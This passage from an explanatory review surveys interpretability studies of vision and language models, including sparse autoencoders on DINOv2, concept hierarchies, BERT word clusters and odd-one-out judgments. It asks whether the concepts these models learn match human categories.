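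Bau and colleagues also replaced each neuron in the layer with a random mixture of all 256. The network behaves exactly as before if the next layer undoes the mixing, but the mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct labels than the original neurons. A match with human words therefore depends on which directions in the activations we examine, and most directions don't match any.

### 32,000 entries and no word list

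A sparse autoencoder searches for useful directions without a list of labels. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied one to DINOv2, a network trained without labels. DINOv2 cuts a picture into 256 patches and produces a vector of 768 numbers for each. It also produces five vectors that don't belong to any patch. One summarizes the picture, and the other four, called "registers", can hold information about the whole scene.

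The dictionary has 32,000 entries, and the autoencoder rebuilds each vector from eight of them. Across 1.4 million ImageNet pictures, these reconstructions account for over 88% of the variation in the vectors. Ordinary sparse autoencoders often produce different dictionaries when researchers retrain them, so Fel and colleagues required every entry to be a weighted average of real activations, which makes the results more repeatable. The remaining variation, less than 12%, could contain concepts too.

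To find out which DINOv2 features are useful, Fel and colleagues trained linear readouts for three tasks: naming the main object, outlining objects and estimating depth. They scored each feature by multiplying its average strength by how far its direction shifts the readout's output. The scores measure how useful the features are for these tasks, which people chose.

### "Elsewhere" features

For many ImageNet categories, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the few most important features was active across most of the picture except on the animal itself. Fel and colleagues tested what this feature depends on by hiding random portions of each picture, running the network 8,000 times, and recording how the feature's activation changed. The animal mattered most, even though the feature looks like a detector for grass or some other background. Without the rabbit, the feature is no longer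 active on the grass around it. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" features because they roughly mean "there is a rabbit in this picture, but not here".

Patches outside an animal can carry evidence of it because DINOv2's patches exchange information. This evidence helps with classification because the readout averages over all the patches. If a rabbit covers 56 of the 256 patches, a feature active on the other 200 can contribute as much as one active on the rabbit, even with less than a third of the effect per patch. Fel and colleagues suggest that spreading the evidence also helps when something partly hides the animal, which is plausible, but they don't test it.

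English has no single word for this category, but people can understand it. "The rabbit's surroundings" comes close, and anyone could learn to mark the right patches from a one-sentence explanation. However, someone who looked only at where the feature was active would probably mislabel it "grass".

"Elsewhere" features also complicate the search for natural latents inside a network. The pixels in a patch of grass usually don't show that a rabbit is nearby, so the rabbit's presence fails Wentworth and Lorell's redundancy condition across patches of the picture. DINOv2's vector for the same patch does, because the network has copied the information there. Redundancy among activations may therefore come from the network's design rather than the scene.

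### Outlines, depth and camera effects

The 50 most important features for outlining objects were all active along edges, such as those of ears, towers and sea urchin spines. Everyday words like "edge" and "outline" describe these features, even if a particular feature is narrower than any word. Human vision also relies on edges, an assumption behind Hoffman and Richards's rule for finding parts.

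To study depth features, Fel and colleagues altered pictures to remove some depth cues and keep others. For example, a blur suppressed shadows, and a warp distorted perspective. The 100 features most relevant to depth fell into three main groups. One responded to converging lines, another to shadows and gradual shading, and the third to changes in the fineness of texture or detail. Vision scientists have long known that people use similar cues to judge depth with one eye. Most people use these cues without naming them, so the network and people seem to share concepts that ordinary vocabulary leaves out. Many features responded to a mixture of cues, which makes them harder to name, even for a specialist.

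Hundreds of features were active only on the registers. They responded to properties of the whole picture, such as motion blur, lighting, wide-angle distortion and the ripples of light cast by water. Photographers have words for most of these. Three other features were active throughout the dataset and indicated only whether a patch was on the left, right or bottom of the picture.

Nearly everything that Fel and colleagues describe is therefore something people can name or learn to name. But they didn't sort all 32,000 features this way, and researchers are more likely to write about features they can identify. The study shows that the dictionary contains much more than object categories, but we can't infer from it what share of the features people could never learn to recognize.

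### Regions instead of directions

A sparse autoencoder treats each concept as a direction, and the further an activation lies along it, the more of the concept is present. On the usual version of this view, the dictionary's entries should be nearly at right angles so that they don't interfere with each other. Fel and colleagues instead found clusters of similar entries and pairs that point in opposite directions, such as white shirts and black shirts. Some of the 32,000 concepts may therefore be opposite ends of the same scale.

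They propose that a patch's vector is a sum of a few mixtures. One mixture might place the patch near "rabbit" among animals, another near "brown" among colours, and another near "fluffy" among textures. In symbols,

x = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = 1 for each group i in use

Here aᵢⱼ is the jth landmark in group i. A concept is then a region, and a patch belongs to it by lying close to its landmarks. The landmarks are the region's corners, so they are more like extreme examples than average ones. Fel and colleagues call this the Minkowski representation hypothesis, after the Minkowski sum, which adds regions together. It draws on Peter Gärdenfors's theory that human concepts are regions in which anything between two members is also a member.

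Part of the case for it comes from how DINOv2 works. Each attention head, a component that moves information between patches, outputs a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights that add up to 1. The layer then adds the heads' outputs. The resulting sum has the right mathematical form, but the vectors being averaged come from the image being processed, so they needn't be stable landmarks like "rabbit".

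The experiments are suggestive at best, and Fel and colleagues themselves call the evidence preliminary. Ten landmarks per picture rebuilt the picture's vectors at least as accurately as the sparse autoencoder did, but the ten were fitted to each picture separately, while the autoencoder had to use one dictionary for all of them. Fel and colleagues also found that a straight line between two patches' vectors quickly leaves the area where real vectors lie, while a bent path through intermediate vectors stays close. It isn't obvious that this favours their proposal, because adding regions of the kind they propose gives another region that contains every straight line between its points. The result fits only if different patches use different groups of landmarks, or if real vectors fill just part of the region.

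Even if they are right, one layer's activations wouldn't determine a unique set of concepts. For example, the interval from 0 to 3 is the sum of the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 2, but also of two intervals from 0 to 1.5. The same problem arises in higher dimensions. Fel and colleagues suggest using earlier layers and attention weights to narrow down the options. Until someone does this, there may be several equally good lists of DINOv2's concepts to compare with a human list.

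### General and specific features

Human categories come in levels, so a network that shares them might have a feature for birds that is active whenever its feature for sparrows is. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) worked out what such a hierarchy requires and tested six kinds of sparse autoencoder. They used activations from DINOv2, from CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, and from Gemma 4 E2B, which handles both images and text. Each autoencoder had about 6,100 features.

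The hierarchy covers any relation between something general and something more specific, so it is looser than a human taxonomy of parts or kinds. In the main example, "tennis" is the parent of "tennis racket", though a racket is not a kind of tennis and isn't quite a part of it either.

| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Each feature has a clear meaning | How alike the pictures that activate it are |
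| Children are more specific than parents | How often the child's pictures are more alike than the parent's |
| Siblings are related | How alike the siblings' typical pictures are |
| A child implies its parent | How often "tennis" is active when "tennis racket" is |
| The parent is at least as strong | How often "tennis" matches or exceeds "tennis racket" when both are active |
| A parent usually comes with a child | How often any child is active when "tennis" is |
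| Strengths rise together | Rank correlation between "tennis" and its strongest child |

None of these measures uses human labels. As a check, Grandien and colleagues applied the first three to ImageNet's human-made hierarchy. In 94% of parent-child pairs, the child category's pictures were more alike than the parent's, so the test of specificity seems to track human levels.

Only one of the six methods comes with a hierarchy. For the others, Grandien and colleagues made feature A the parent of feature B if A was active at least 90% of the time that B was, giving more weight to strong activations. The next table gives their results for CLIP. The correlation measures whether features with similar pictures are close together in the hierarchy. A perfect fit would score 1.

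| Method | Features in the hierarchy | Features below the second level | Correlation | Variation left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: keep the 64 strongest features | 2,120 | 80 | 0.19 | 11% |
| Weighted groups of features (EWG-SAE) | 974 | 3 | 0.02 | 14% |
| Nested dictionaries (ArchMSAE) | 1,012 | 2 | 0.22 | 11% |
| Nested numbers of active features (ActMSAE) | 3,341 | 1,147 | 0.25 | 11% |
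| Fixed tree (H-SAE) | 6,137 | 0 | 0.08 | 11% |
| One feature at a time (MP-SAE) | 0 | none | none | 6% |

MP-SAE rebuilt the activations best but produced no hierarchy. It picks each new feature to explain whatever the previous ones left over, so similar features are rarely active together. ActMSAE, which has to rebuild the activations with 64 features, then with 128, and so on up to all of them, was the only method to find many features below the second level. But about 1,700 of its features overlap heavily with a sibling (both are active in more than half of the pictures that activate either), so some of the extra depth may come from near-duplicates.

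The fixed tree has 361 parents with 16 children each. The children were usually less specific than their parents, when they should be more specific. For example, one parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, but its children responded to pictures with no clear connection to it. Building a tree into an autoencoder therefore doesn't ensure that the autoencoder learns a meaningful hierarchy.

ActMSAE found some sensible groups. One feature for birds had a child feature for chickens, which had its own children for roosters, hens and eggs. The bird group also included angels, probably because of their wings. Another feature covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. CLIP learned from captions, in which "pool" can mean any of these. This feature matches an English word but no natural category, so agreement with human vocabulary isn't always evidence that a network has found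 real structure.

The differences between the methods were much the same on all three networks. The hierarchy therefore seems to depend more on the autoencoder than on the network, so a flat dictionary is weak evidence that the network lacks a hierarchy.

### How "tennis racket" can silence "tennis"

One reason for missing levels is absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of its general parent. Suppose a network represents a tennis match as a vector *t*, and a match with a visible racket as *t + r*. A dictionary with the entries *t* and *r* needs two active features for the second picture, while one with the entries *t* and *t + r* needs only one. Training rewards autoencoders for using few features, so it favours the second dictionary, where the "tennis" feature is inactive whenever a racket is visible.

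That feature responds to tennis pictures with no racket in view, a category that probably has no word in any language. The vector *t* is still present in every tennis picture, so the feature doesn't show that the network uses a concept people lack. The strange category arises because the autoencoder is trained to represent each picture with fewer features.

Grandien and colleagues also describe a softer form of absorption, in which both features are active but "tennis" gets weaker as "tennis racket" gets stronger. With every method they could score, the strengths of parents and children rose together on average, but many families showed the opposite pattern. The methods with nested training reduced the hard form of absorption but still had the soft one. A child that is stronger than its parent isn't always a fault, though. If a picture shows an egg, a model can reasonably assign a higher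 probability to it being an egg than to it having come from a chicken.

The 90% rule probably leaves out the worst cases. If the "tennis" feature doesn't activate on most pictures of rackets, the rule never links the two features, so the pair doesn't count against the hierarchy. Only about a third of the standard autoencoder's features are in its hierarchy, and some of the rest may lack a parent for this reason.

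### What a classifier confuses

Absorption can't affect a test that uses a model's final outputs instead of a dictionary. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a model tends to confuse things it represents as similar. It adds up a classifier's probabilities for each category along a human-made tree and measures how much of the uncertainty disappears at the next level up.

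Suppose a classifier splits its probability 60%, 20% and 20% among three categories, which is 1.37 bits of uncertainty. If all three are kinds of tree, the uncertainty falls to zero at the level of "tree". If they are shark, whale and dolphin, in that order, the human taxonomy puts the shark with fish and the other two with aquatic mammals, so 0.97 bits remain. If no two of the three share a broader category, all 1.37 bits remain.

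Boggust and colleagues tested a small network on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 categories that the dataset's makers sorted into 20 groups of five. The network was right 67.7% of the time. For nearly half of the pictures, its predictions fell within a single category or group, and these pictures accounted for only 18% of its mistakes. Half of its mistakes came from pictures for which its predictions were spread across four or more unrelated concepts. The human groups fit some categories much better than others. For pictures of babies, boys, girls, men and women, grouping the categories as "people" removed 74% of the network's uncertainty, while groups like "medium mammals" removed little.

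Some of the mismatch comes from flaws in the human tree. CIFAR-100 splits vehicles into two arbitrary groups because every group had to contain exactly five categories. The network confused sharks with whales, but "large sea animals" is a good human concept, even if a zoologist wouldn't use it for classification. In another part of the study, medical coding experts compared hospital records with an international classification of diseases. The discrepancies pointed to known problems in the classification, some of which the World Health Organization had recently addressed.

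Confusion between classes is also an imperfect guide to concepts. CIFAR-100's pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and at that size a person might mistake a grey elephant for a grey mushroom without thinking the two belong together. A fairer test would compare the network's confusions with people's confusions on the same pictures.

### Objects that nobody named

Human labels can influence both the concepts a network learns in training and the test researchers use afterwards. In *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025) studied a network trained with much less human labelling. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues had trained it on about 200 hours of video from a camera worn by one child from 6 to 25 months old, and on transcripts of what adults said to the child. Ke and colleagues asked whether the network had units for objects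 that the transcripts never mention, such as a rug.

CLIP was used to label each unit with the best-fitting word from a list of 30,427. These labels alone are weak evidence. Every unit gets a word, even if none fits, and some labels were clearly wrong. The labels covered just under half of the 200 kinds of object in a test collection, but those for a network with random weights covered about 28%.

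In a second test, which gives better evidence, Ke and colleagues showed the network four pictures and checked whether the unit labelled "rug", for example, was most active for the rug. Units for objects missing from the transcripts were correct 76.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for objects the transcripts mentioned and 25% for guessing. Another network, trained on the same child's video without any words, scored 78.0% on the unmentioned objects and 77.5% on the mentioned ones. Having an object's name in the transcripts seems to have made little difference to whether the network could pick out the object.

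This supports the idea that some human categories can be found in visual experience before anyone names them. But the test was fairly easy. It included only objects for which some unit already had the right label, and Ke and colleagues chose those labels partly by using pictures from the same collection. The three wrong pictures were chosen at random, so colour or rough shape may often have been enough to tell, say, a rug from a calculator.

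The network's early layers resembled those of CLIP and of a network trained on ImageNet, but its last layer resembled no layer of either. The network also had fewer units for objects and scenes than the ImageNet network. Ke and colleagues attribute this to the limited variety of what the child saw. The amount of video may matter too, since 200 hours is only a few percent of a child's waking time over those 19 months.

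## Do language models' discovered categories match those of linguists and dictionaries?

Language models divide sentences and group words in ways that linguists mostly recognize, but the groups are often narrower than the standard categories, and some are based on spelling instead of meaning. Agreement is also weaker evidence for natural abstractions here than in vision, because English text already contains human divisions and categories, while a photograph of a wing doesn't mark where people think the wing ends. The text is already divided into words, and a phrase like "robins and other birds" explicitly places robins in a human category.

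### Phrases

Linguists divide sentences into phrases, which can contain other phrases. In "the bird built a nest", the noun phrase "a nest" is part of the verb phrase "built a nest". A treebank is a collection of sentences that people have divided this way. For English, researchers usually use the Penn Treebank, mostly its Wall Street Journal articles.

Li, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Heads-up! Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Self-Attention Heads*, extracted trees from language models such as BERT without using any human trees. They used the models' attention heads. For each word, a head has a set of weights that determine how much the word draws on every other word in the sentence. The method assumes that words in the same phrase have similar weights, and gives every stretch of words a cost:

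cost of a stretch = average difference between its words' weights + lowest total cost of splitting it in two

A single word scores zero, and the method picks the tree with the lowest total score. Suppose that in "the bird sang" the weights of "the" and "bird" differ by 0.1, and those of "bird" and "sang" by 0.6. The whole sentence has the same score however we split it, so the method compares 0.1 for grouping "the bird" with 0.6 for grouping "bird sang", and picks "the bird".

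Most of a model's many heads don't follow phrases. Earlier researchers picked the heads that did best on human-labelled sentences. Li and colleagues instead ranked heads by the scores of their best trees, where lower is better. On this score alone, a head that gives every word the same weights would rank first, because all its trees score zero. They therefore also rewarded differences between the two halves of a split, and counted longer stretches more heavily so that the reward wouldn't simply favour heads in which every word differs from every other.

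Researchers score the trees with F1, which combines the percentage of the model's phrases that appear in the human tree with the percentage of the human tree's phrases that appear in the model's. Excluding single words and the whole sentence, the human tree for "the bird built a nest" has three phrases: "the bird", "built a nest" and "a nest". A rule that always branches right, splitting off one word at a time from the left, gives "bird built a nest", "built a nest" and "a nest". Two of these three are in the human tree, so the F1 is 67. Always branching left gets only "the bird" right and scores 33.

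On the Penn Treebank, Li and colleagues report scores of 39.4 for always branching right and 8.7 for always branching left. Right branching does well because English usually puts verbs before their objects and prepositions before their nouns. *Neural Language Modeling by Jointly Learning Syntax and Lexicon* (2017) points out that this baseline already contains a significant fact about English. In Japanese, which puts verbs last, left branching scores higher. *Co-training an Unsupervised Constituency Parser with Weak Supervision* (2021) reports 29.4 for branching left and 9.8 for branching right.

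The best systems of 2020 and 2021 scored above 60 in English. Cao, Kitaev and Klein (2020), in *Unsupervised Parsing via Constituency Tests*, reached 62.8 with a test that linguists use. They changed part of a sentence, for example by replacing a stretch of words with a pronoun, and had a model judge whether the result was grammatical. "The bird built it" is grammatical, so "a nest" is probably a phrase, while "the bird it nest" shows that "built a" isn't one. *Unsupervised Full Constituency Parsing with Neighboring Distribution Divergence* (2021) also passed 60, using BERT and constraints on which parts of speech a phrase can contain.

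These scores are well above the right-branching rule's, but they partly reflect human input. The pronoun test is the linguists' own criterion for a phrase, so Cao and colleagues' result shows that a model can apply that criterion, not that it would divide sentences the same way without it. In *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing*, Shi, Livescu and Gimpel (2020) found that several supposedly unsupervised systems had settings tuned on 1,700 labelled sentences. An ordinary parser trained on 50 labelled sentences, with five more for tuning, beat all of them.

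Li and colleagues' system used no labelled sentences. It did better than earlier attention-based methods run without labels, and could match those that used labels to choose a single head or layer. It fell short of the best earlier method, which used labels to choose and combine several heads. The heads that Li and colleagues chose using English also worked in other languages. In five of nine languages, they did as well as a single head or layer chosen with labelled sentences from that language.

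The kind of phrase matters too. English verb phrases often run to the end of their clause, so a rule that always branches right finds many of them without any learning. A subject like "the bird" is a better test because the rule misses it. Longer noun phrases cause a different problem, because the Penn Treebank usually leaves a phrase like "a small brown bird" undivided, while most of these systems split every phrase in two. They have to add phrases such as "brown bird", which count as errors. Many people would accept "brown bird" as a unit, so the systems and the treebank differ here in how finely they divide the phrase. Li and colleagues similarly note that a model could learn valid phrases that the annotation guidelines don't include.

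### A thousand groups of words

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, looked for groups of words instead. They took about 210,000 word occurrences from 2018 news articles and recorded BERT's vector for each at every layer. The same word has different vectors in different sentences. They started with every vector in its own group and repeatedly merged the two groups whose union added the least variation within groups, stopping at 1,000 groups per layer.

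They then compared the groups with several human lists, including parts of speech, semantic tags like "person" and "colour", and the broad categories of WordNet, a large dictionary-like database that arranges words by meaning. A group matched a label if the label applied to at least 90% of its words. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to seven models. The table gives the percentage of groups that matched each list. A group can match more than one.

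| Human list | BERT, last layer | Seven models, average over layers |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 30 | 13–26 |
| Capitalization | 23 | 7–11 |
| Semantic tags | 10 | 7–16 |
| Detailed grammatical roles | 9 | up to 14 |
| Simple phrase types | 6 | up to 7 |
| WordNet | 4 | 11–21 |
| Psychological word lists | 1.5 | 5–16 |
| Shared letter sequences | 2 | up to 48 |

When a match with any list counted, overall match rates ranged from 43.6% for XLNet to 72.4% for XLM-R, a model trained on many languages. XLM-R's higher rate isn't good evidence that its concepts are especially human, because multilingual models cut words into smaller pieces, and many of their groups contain words that share a piece, whatever the words mean. Sajjad and colleagues counted these groups as matches with a "human-defined concept", although people don't normally categorize words by whether they contain a piece such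 as *ace*.

Under the 90% rule, a group of nouns also matches "noun" even if it contains a tiny fraction of all nouns. In BERT's last layer, 297 groups matched the part-of-speech list, which has 48 labels, so most of these groups must be narrower than the labels they match. One group contained decimal numbers used as percentages, as in "9.6%", and another contained decimal numbers used for money, as in "9.6 billion euros". Both match "cardinal number", but the list has no separate label for either use.

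Small groups also match too easily. If half of all words were nouns, a random pair of words would match "noun" one time in four, while a random group of ten would be at least 90% nouns only about once in a hundred tries. Sajjad and colleagues knew this and chose 1,000 groups as a compromise between many tiny groups and a few huge ones. They got similar patterns with 600.

When Dalvi and colleagues merged the parts of speech into nine broader classes, the share of matching groups in the last layer rose from 30% to 50%. Sajjad and colleagues also tried broader grammatical and semantic labels, which raised XLNet's overall figure to 55.3% and XLM-R's to 81.0%. BERT, for example, seems to group verbs of different tenses together but keep verbs apart from nouns. So some of its groups are finer than the linguists' categories, and others are coarser.

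The matches also change from layer to layer. Groups based on spelling are most common near the input, while groups based on grammar are more common in the middle and upper layers. WordNet matches are most common near the input and decline later. Sajjad and colleagues explain that both the WordNet labels, as they used them, and the vectors at the input ignore context. A later layer may separate two uses of a word that have the same WordNet label. In that case, a lower match would mean that the model had become more sensitive to meaning.

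### Groups that match no list

Three annotators examined 279 of the groups from BERT's last layer, along with the sentences the words came from, and judged 243 (87%) to be meaningful. Only 4% of that layer's groups had matched WordNet, so people can make sense of far more of BERT's groups than WordNet covers. However, annotators looking for a connection will sometimes find one that isn't there. Their agreement was also decent but not complete, at 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

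People would accept many of the groups outside the lists once they saw them. BERT had separate groups for land animals, sea animals and flying animals, and one for dates in the 1700s and 1800s. Other groups crossed grammatical categories, such as one that mixed place names with the related adjectives and another that mixed past and present forms of verbs about thinking. A quarter of BERT's groups fit a combination of two or three parts of speech, though almost any group would fit a large enough combination.

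One of BERT's groups contained "Granny" and "Aunt" along with "Maid", "Nanny" and "housekeeper". It also included "housekeeping" from a headline about welfare staff that had nothing to do with women. Most English speakers would recognize the association of women with housework, but it is a stereotype that BERT picked up from people's writing. When a model's categories match people's, the match can reflect people's habits as well as their knowledge.

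Other groups depend on spelling or position. An early layer of BERT grouped words containing "ace", and 3.5% of the groups in the last layer consisted mostly of words that opened a sentence. These groups are easy to understand, but they describe how the text is written and how the model splits it, so they wouldn't be good candidates for natural abstractions even if every language model had them.

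The annotators couldn't make sense of the remaining 36 groups. Dalvi and colleagues consider it plausible that BERT learns some relations between words that people can't comprehend. A more mundane explanation is that the clustering method had to put every word somewhere, so some groups may just be leftover words. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know whether the same groups appear when researchers change the number of groups, and whether removing them affects the model's predictions.

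### Features and hierarchies

Sparse autoencoders avoid some of this problem because a word or sentence can activate several features instead of having to fit into one group. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 12,288 features on E5, a model that turns each sentence into a single vector for search. For each feature, GPT-4o-mini read the ten sentences that activated it most and either named what they had in common or marked the feature "Unlabelable".

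The results include the same kinds of unit as BERT's groups. One feature responded to reviews of films and albums, and another to descriptions of rhyme schemes. A third responded to both "Rosetta" and "Rosemont", which share little except their first letters, and a fourth to the number 21, whether as a player's shirt number or a death toll. Another responded to "Ajax" as a football club, a warship and a Greek hero, much as CLIP's feature responded to both swimming pools and billiard tables.

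GPT-4o-mini labeled most of the features that Shin and Kim gave it, but they included only features whose directions were clearly distinct from the others. GPT-4o-mini was also trained on human text, so it may tend to describe features in familiar terms.

O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025), in *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared features directly with human taxonomies. Several groups have written formal descriptions of academic conferences, each with its own classes, such as "Author" and "Paper". The study used 174 human-made matches between classes in different descriptions. The researchers fed short texts about the classes to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, and tested whether matched classes activated similar features.

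For short English texts, the correlation between feature similarity and human matches was only 0.09. O'Reilly and colleagues then translated each text into French or Chinese, kept only the features that were active in both languages, and averaged their strengths. This raised the correlation to 0.39 with French and 0.33 with Chinese. For longer texts, it rose from 0.18 to 0.20 with French and 0.35 with Chinese. The features evidently depend partly on the wording of one language, and comparing translations removes some of that dependence.

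The remaining features are hard to interpret. For the longer description of "Author", only three features were active in both English and Chinese. Their automatic labels referred to the word piece "Sant", numbers and technical symbols, and the letter "N", none of which has anything to do with authors. The labels may be wrong, or the concept may be spread over several features that make no sense individually. Either way, a model can partly reproduce a human taxonomy without having a recognizable feature for each category.

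Other researchers have built a hierarchy into the autoencoder. They draw on a finding by Kiho Park and colleagues that language models represent a specific concept as a general one plus a refinement:

corgi = dog + (what distinguishes a corgi from other dogs)

In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) built a sparse autoencoder in which every general feature has its own small dictionary of specific features. A specific feature can be active only when its parent is, and at most one specific feature per parent can be active at a time. The researchers trained the autoencoder on a billion vectors from Gemma 2 2B, and it reconstructed them more accurately than an ordinary sparse autoencoder did.

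One general feature responded to marriage in several languages, including the Hindi word *shaadi* and the Serbian *svadba*. More specific features under it responded to divorce, engagement and marriage itself. The engagement feature also responded to a proposed tie-up between Oracle and another company. These ideas are clearly related, but a dictionary wouldn't list divorce as a kind of marriage. The autoencoder would also have produced a tree regardless of what the model had learned, and it produced one when Grandien and colleagues applied the same design to image models.

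### Birds and typical birds

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compares whole categories in language models with human judgments from three psychology studies from the 1970s. Participants judged how well items fit categories such as furniture, birds and clothing. A robin is a typical bird, for example, and a dress is more typical clothing than a bandage. The combined data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories.

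Shani and colleagues used k-means to sort the vectors for these words from more than 40 language models into as many groups as there were human categories. They measured agreement with adjusted mutual information, a version of NMI that corrects for chance. Agreement averaged about 0.45 for the input vectors and about 0.55 at each model's best layer, so the groups are similar to the human categories but far from identical.

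The larger version of BERT, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, at least as high as models 100 times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, which learn one vector per word from the words that occur near it, scored nearly as high as the best layers of much newer language models. In OLMo, whose developers released copies from throughout its training, agreement reached about 0.45 early on and improved slowly after that.

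If counting neighbouring words is nearly enough to recover "bird" and "furniture", these categories must be present in the statistics of ordinary text. *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* reports a similar match with databases such as Wikidata and suggests that models learn this shared human knowledge from raw text. People presumably write about birds in similar ways because birds are alike. But the test can't distinguish a model that has learned these similarities from one that has only learned how English speakers talk.

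The agreement was much weaker within categories. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's vector was to the vector for its category name, then compared this with people's ratings of how typical the item was. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT's input vectors, but below 0.15 for most of the models that generate text. The layers that best separated the categories correlated less with the typicality ratings than the input vectors did.

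This may partly be due to the measurement. A model may not use the distance between two word vectors to judge whether a robin is a typical bird, and Shani and colleagues didn't ask the models to make that judgment. Still, if people think of a category as having a centre and a fuzzy edge, a model can be mostly right about what belongs in the category without having the same concept.

Shani and colleagues also conclude that language models compress meaning more aggressively than people do. They scored a set of categories by

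L = I(X; C) + average squared distance of each item from the centre of its category

The first term is the number of bits that an item's category provides about which item it is. For eight items in two groups of four, it is 1 bit. A lower L is supposed to mean a more efficient set of categories, and the models' groups always had a lower L than the human ones. But the distances are between the model's own vectors, and k-means picks groups that make those distances small, so the models' groups would probably have a lower L even if people's categories were more efficient for people.

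### Which one is the odd one out?

Asking models for judgments avoids having to choose a measure of distance between vectors. In an odd-one-out task, a person or model picks the least similar of three objects. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) starts with 4.7 million such choices that people had made about pictures of 1,854 everyday objects. It adds a similar number from ChatGPT-3.5, which received written descriptions, and from Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which received the pictures. Both models are now several generations old.

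From each set of choices, Du and colleagues estimated non-negative scores for every object on 66 dimensions. An almond, for example, scores high on a dimension for food. Objects with similar scores tend to be the pair left after the odd one is removed. Du and colleagues chose 66 dimensions to match the number that earlier researchers had found in the human data.

| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
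|---|---|---|---|
| Choices predicted correctly (chance is 33%) | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Best possible, given inconsistent answers | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human one | 31 | 42 | – |
| Dimensions that are easy to interpret | 60 | 57 | 62 |

The overlap is substantial, with shared dimensions for animals, food, vehicles and electronics. But a correlation of 0.4 means that one dimension accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other, so "shared" overstates the similarity. The dimensions predict people's choices almost as well as possible, but fall further short of that limit for both models. The comparison therefore leaves out some of what drives the models' choices, and we can't assume that this part is as humanlike as the rest.

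Many of the mismatches are differences in how finely categories are divided. ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions separated fruits from vegetables, wild animals from livestock, and frozen treats from hot drinks. Gemini had a dimension for insects that combined two human dimensions, "animal-related" and "disgusting". All of these dimensions are easy to understand.

The models differ more from people on colour and shape. People had dimensions for red, white and black, and for tubular and spherical things. ChatGPT-3.5 had none of these, which isn't surprising for a model that received only text. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, found the same kind of gap across about 4,442 words. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that Llama 3 70B also diverged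 from people on visual dimensions. A defender of natural abstractions can attribute these gaps to missing input. That explanation works less well for Gemini, which received the pictures and had some dimensions for shape but none for red or black.

The instructions also introduced human categories. ChatGPT-3.5 received object descriptions from WordNet, Google and Wikipedia, and definitions often begin by naming the object's category. This may be why ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions placed objects in the correct one of 18 human categories 83.4% of the time, compared with 78.3% for Gemini, which received pictures instead. The human dimensions were correct 87.1% of the time.

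Four of the human dimensions were also hard to interpret. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026), which uses the human dimensions to make newer models judge more like people, lists labels such as "repetitive or spiky", "wood-related or brown" and "coarse pattern or many things". People evidently rely on some similarities they have no single word for, so a model dimension that we can't name could still be one that people use.

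A language model also may not have only one set of dimensions to compare. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) used 3,600 human similarity judgments to place words on a three-dimensional map. The map predicted 75% of held-out judgments, about as often as two people agreed with each other. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) reports that, in that study, the structure of people's concepts stayed the same across cultures, while that of language models changed with the task. If this is still true of newer models, a match on the odd-one-out task might not carry over when the same model lists an object's properties or sorts objects into kinds.

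## Do different models converge, and are the shared concepts the human ones?

A unit that appears in dozens of models is unlikely to be a quirk of any one of them. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) looked for such units in 162 vision models. People could interpret nearly all of the most widely shared units but few of the least shared. Even the most widely shared units matched only partly across models.

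### Fifty dimensions per model

Mahner and colleagues studied a collection of models that included 99 convolutional networks, 51 transformers and 12 networks of other designs. Some had learned from labelled photographs, some from unlabelled ones and some from pictures with captions. The researchers gave every model the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of everyday object, and recorded the activations in its second-to-last layer.

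These activations can't be compared directly, because the layers have different sizes and the seventh neuron in one network has no particular relation to the seventh in another. So for each model, Mahner and colleagues made a table of how similar it represents every pair of photographs as being. If zᵢ is the model's vector for photograph i, then

Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

This value is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they get further apart. How quickly it falls depends on σ, which is chosen separately for each model. The rows and columns of every table correspond to the same photographs, whatever the size of the original layer.

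The next step was a version of non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates the table by

S ≈ WWᵀ

W has one row per photograph, one column for each of 50 dimensions, and no negative entries. For example, a column with high scores for dogs, horses and cows and scores near zero for everything else is an animal dimension. Two photographs count as similar if they score high on the same dimensions.

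To measure whether a dimension reappears in another model, Mahner and colleagues used the squared cosine between the two columns. Suppose there are only four photographs, of a dog, a cat, a car and a truck. One model's dimension gives them scores of 4, 3, 0 and 0, and another model's gives them 3, 4, 0 and 0. The squared cosine is

(4·3 + 3·4)² / (25 · 25) ≈ 0.92

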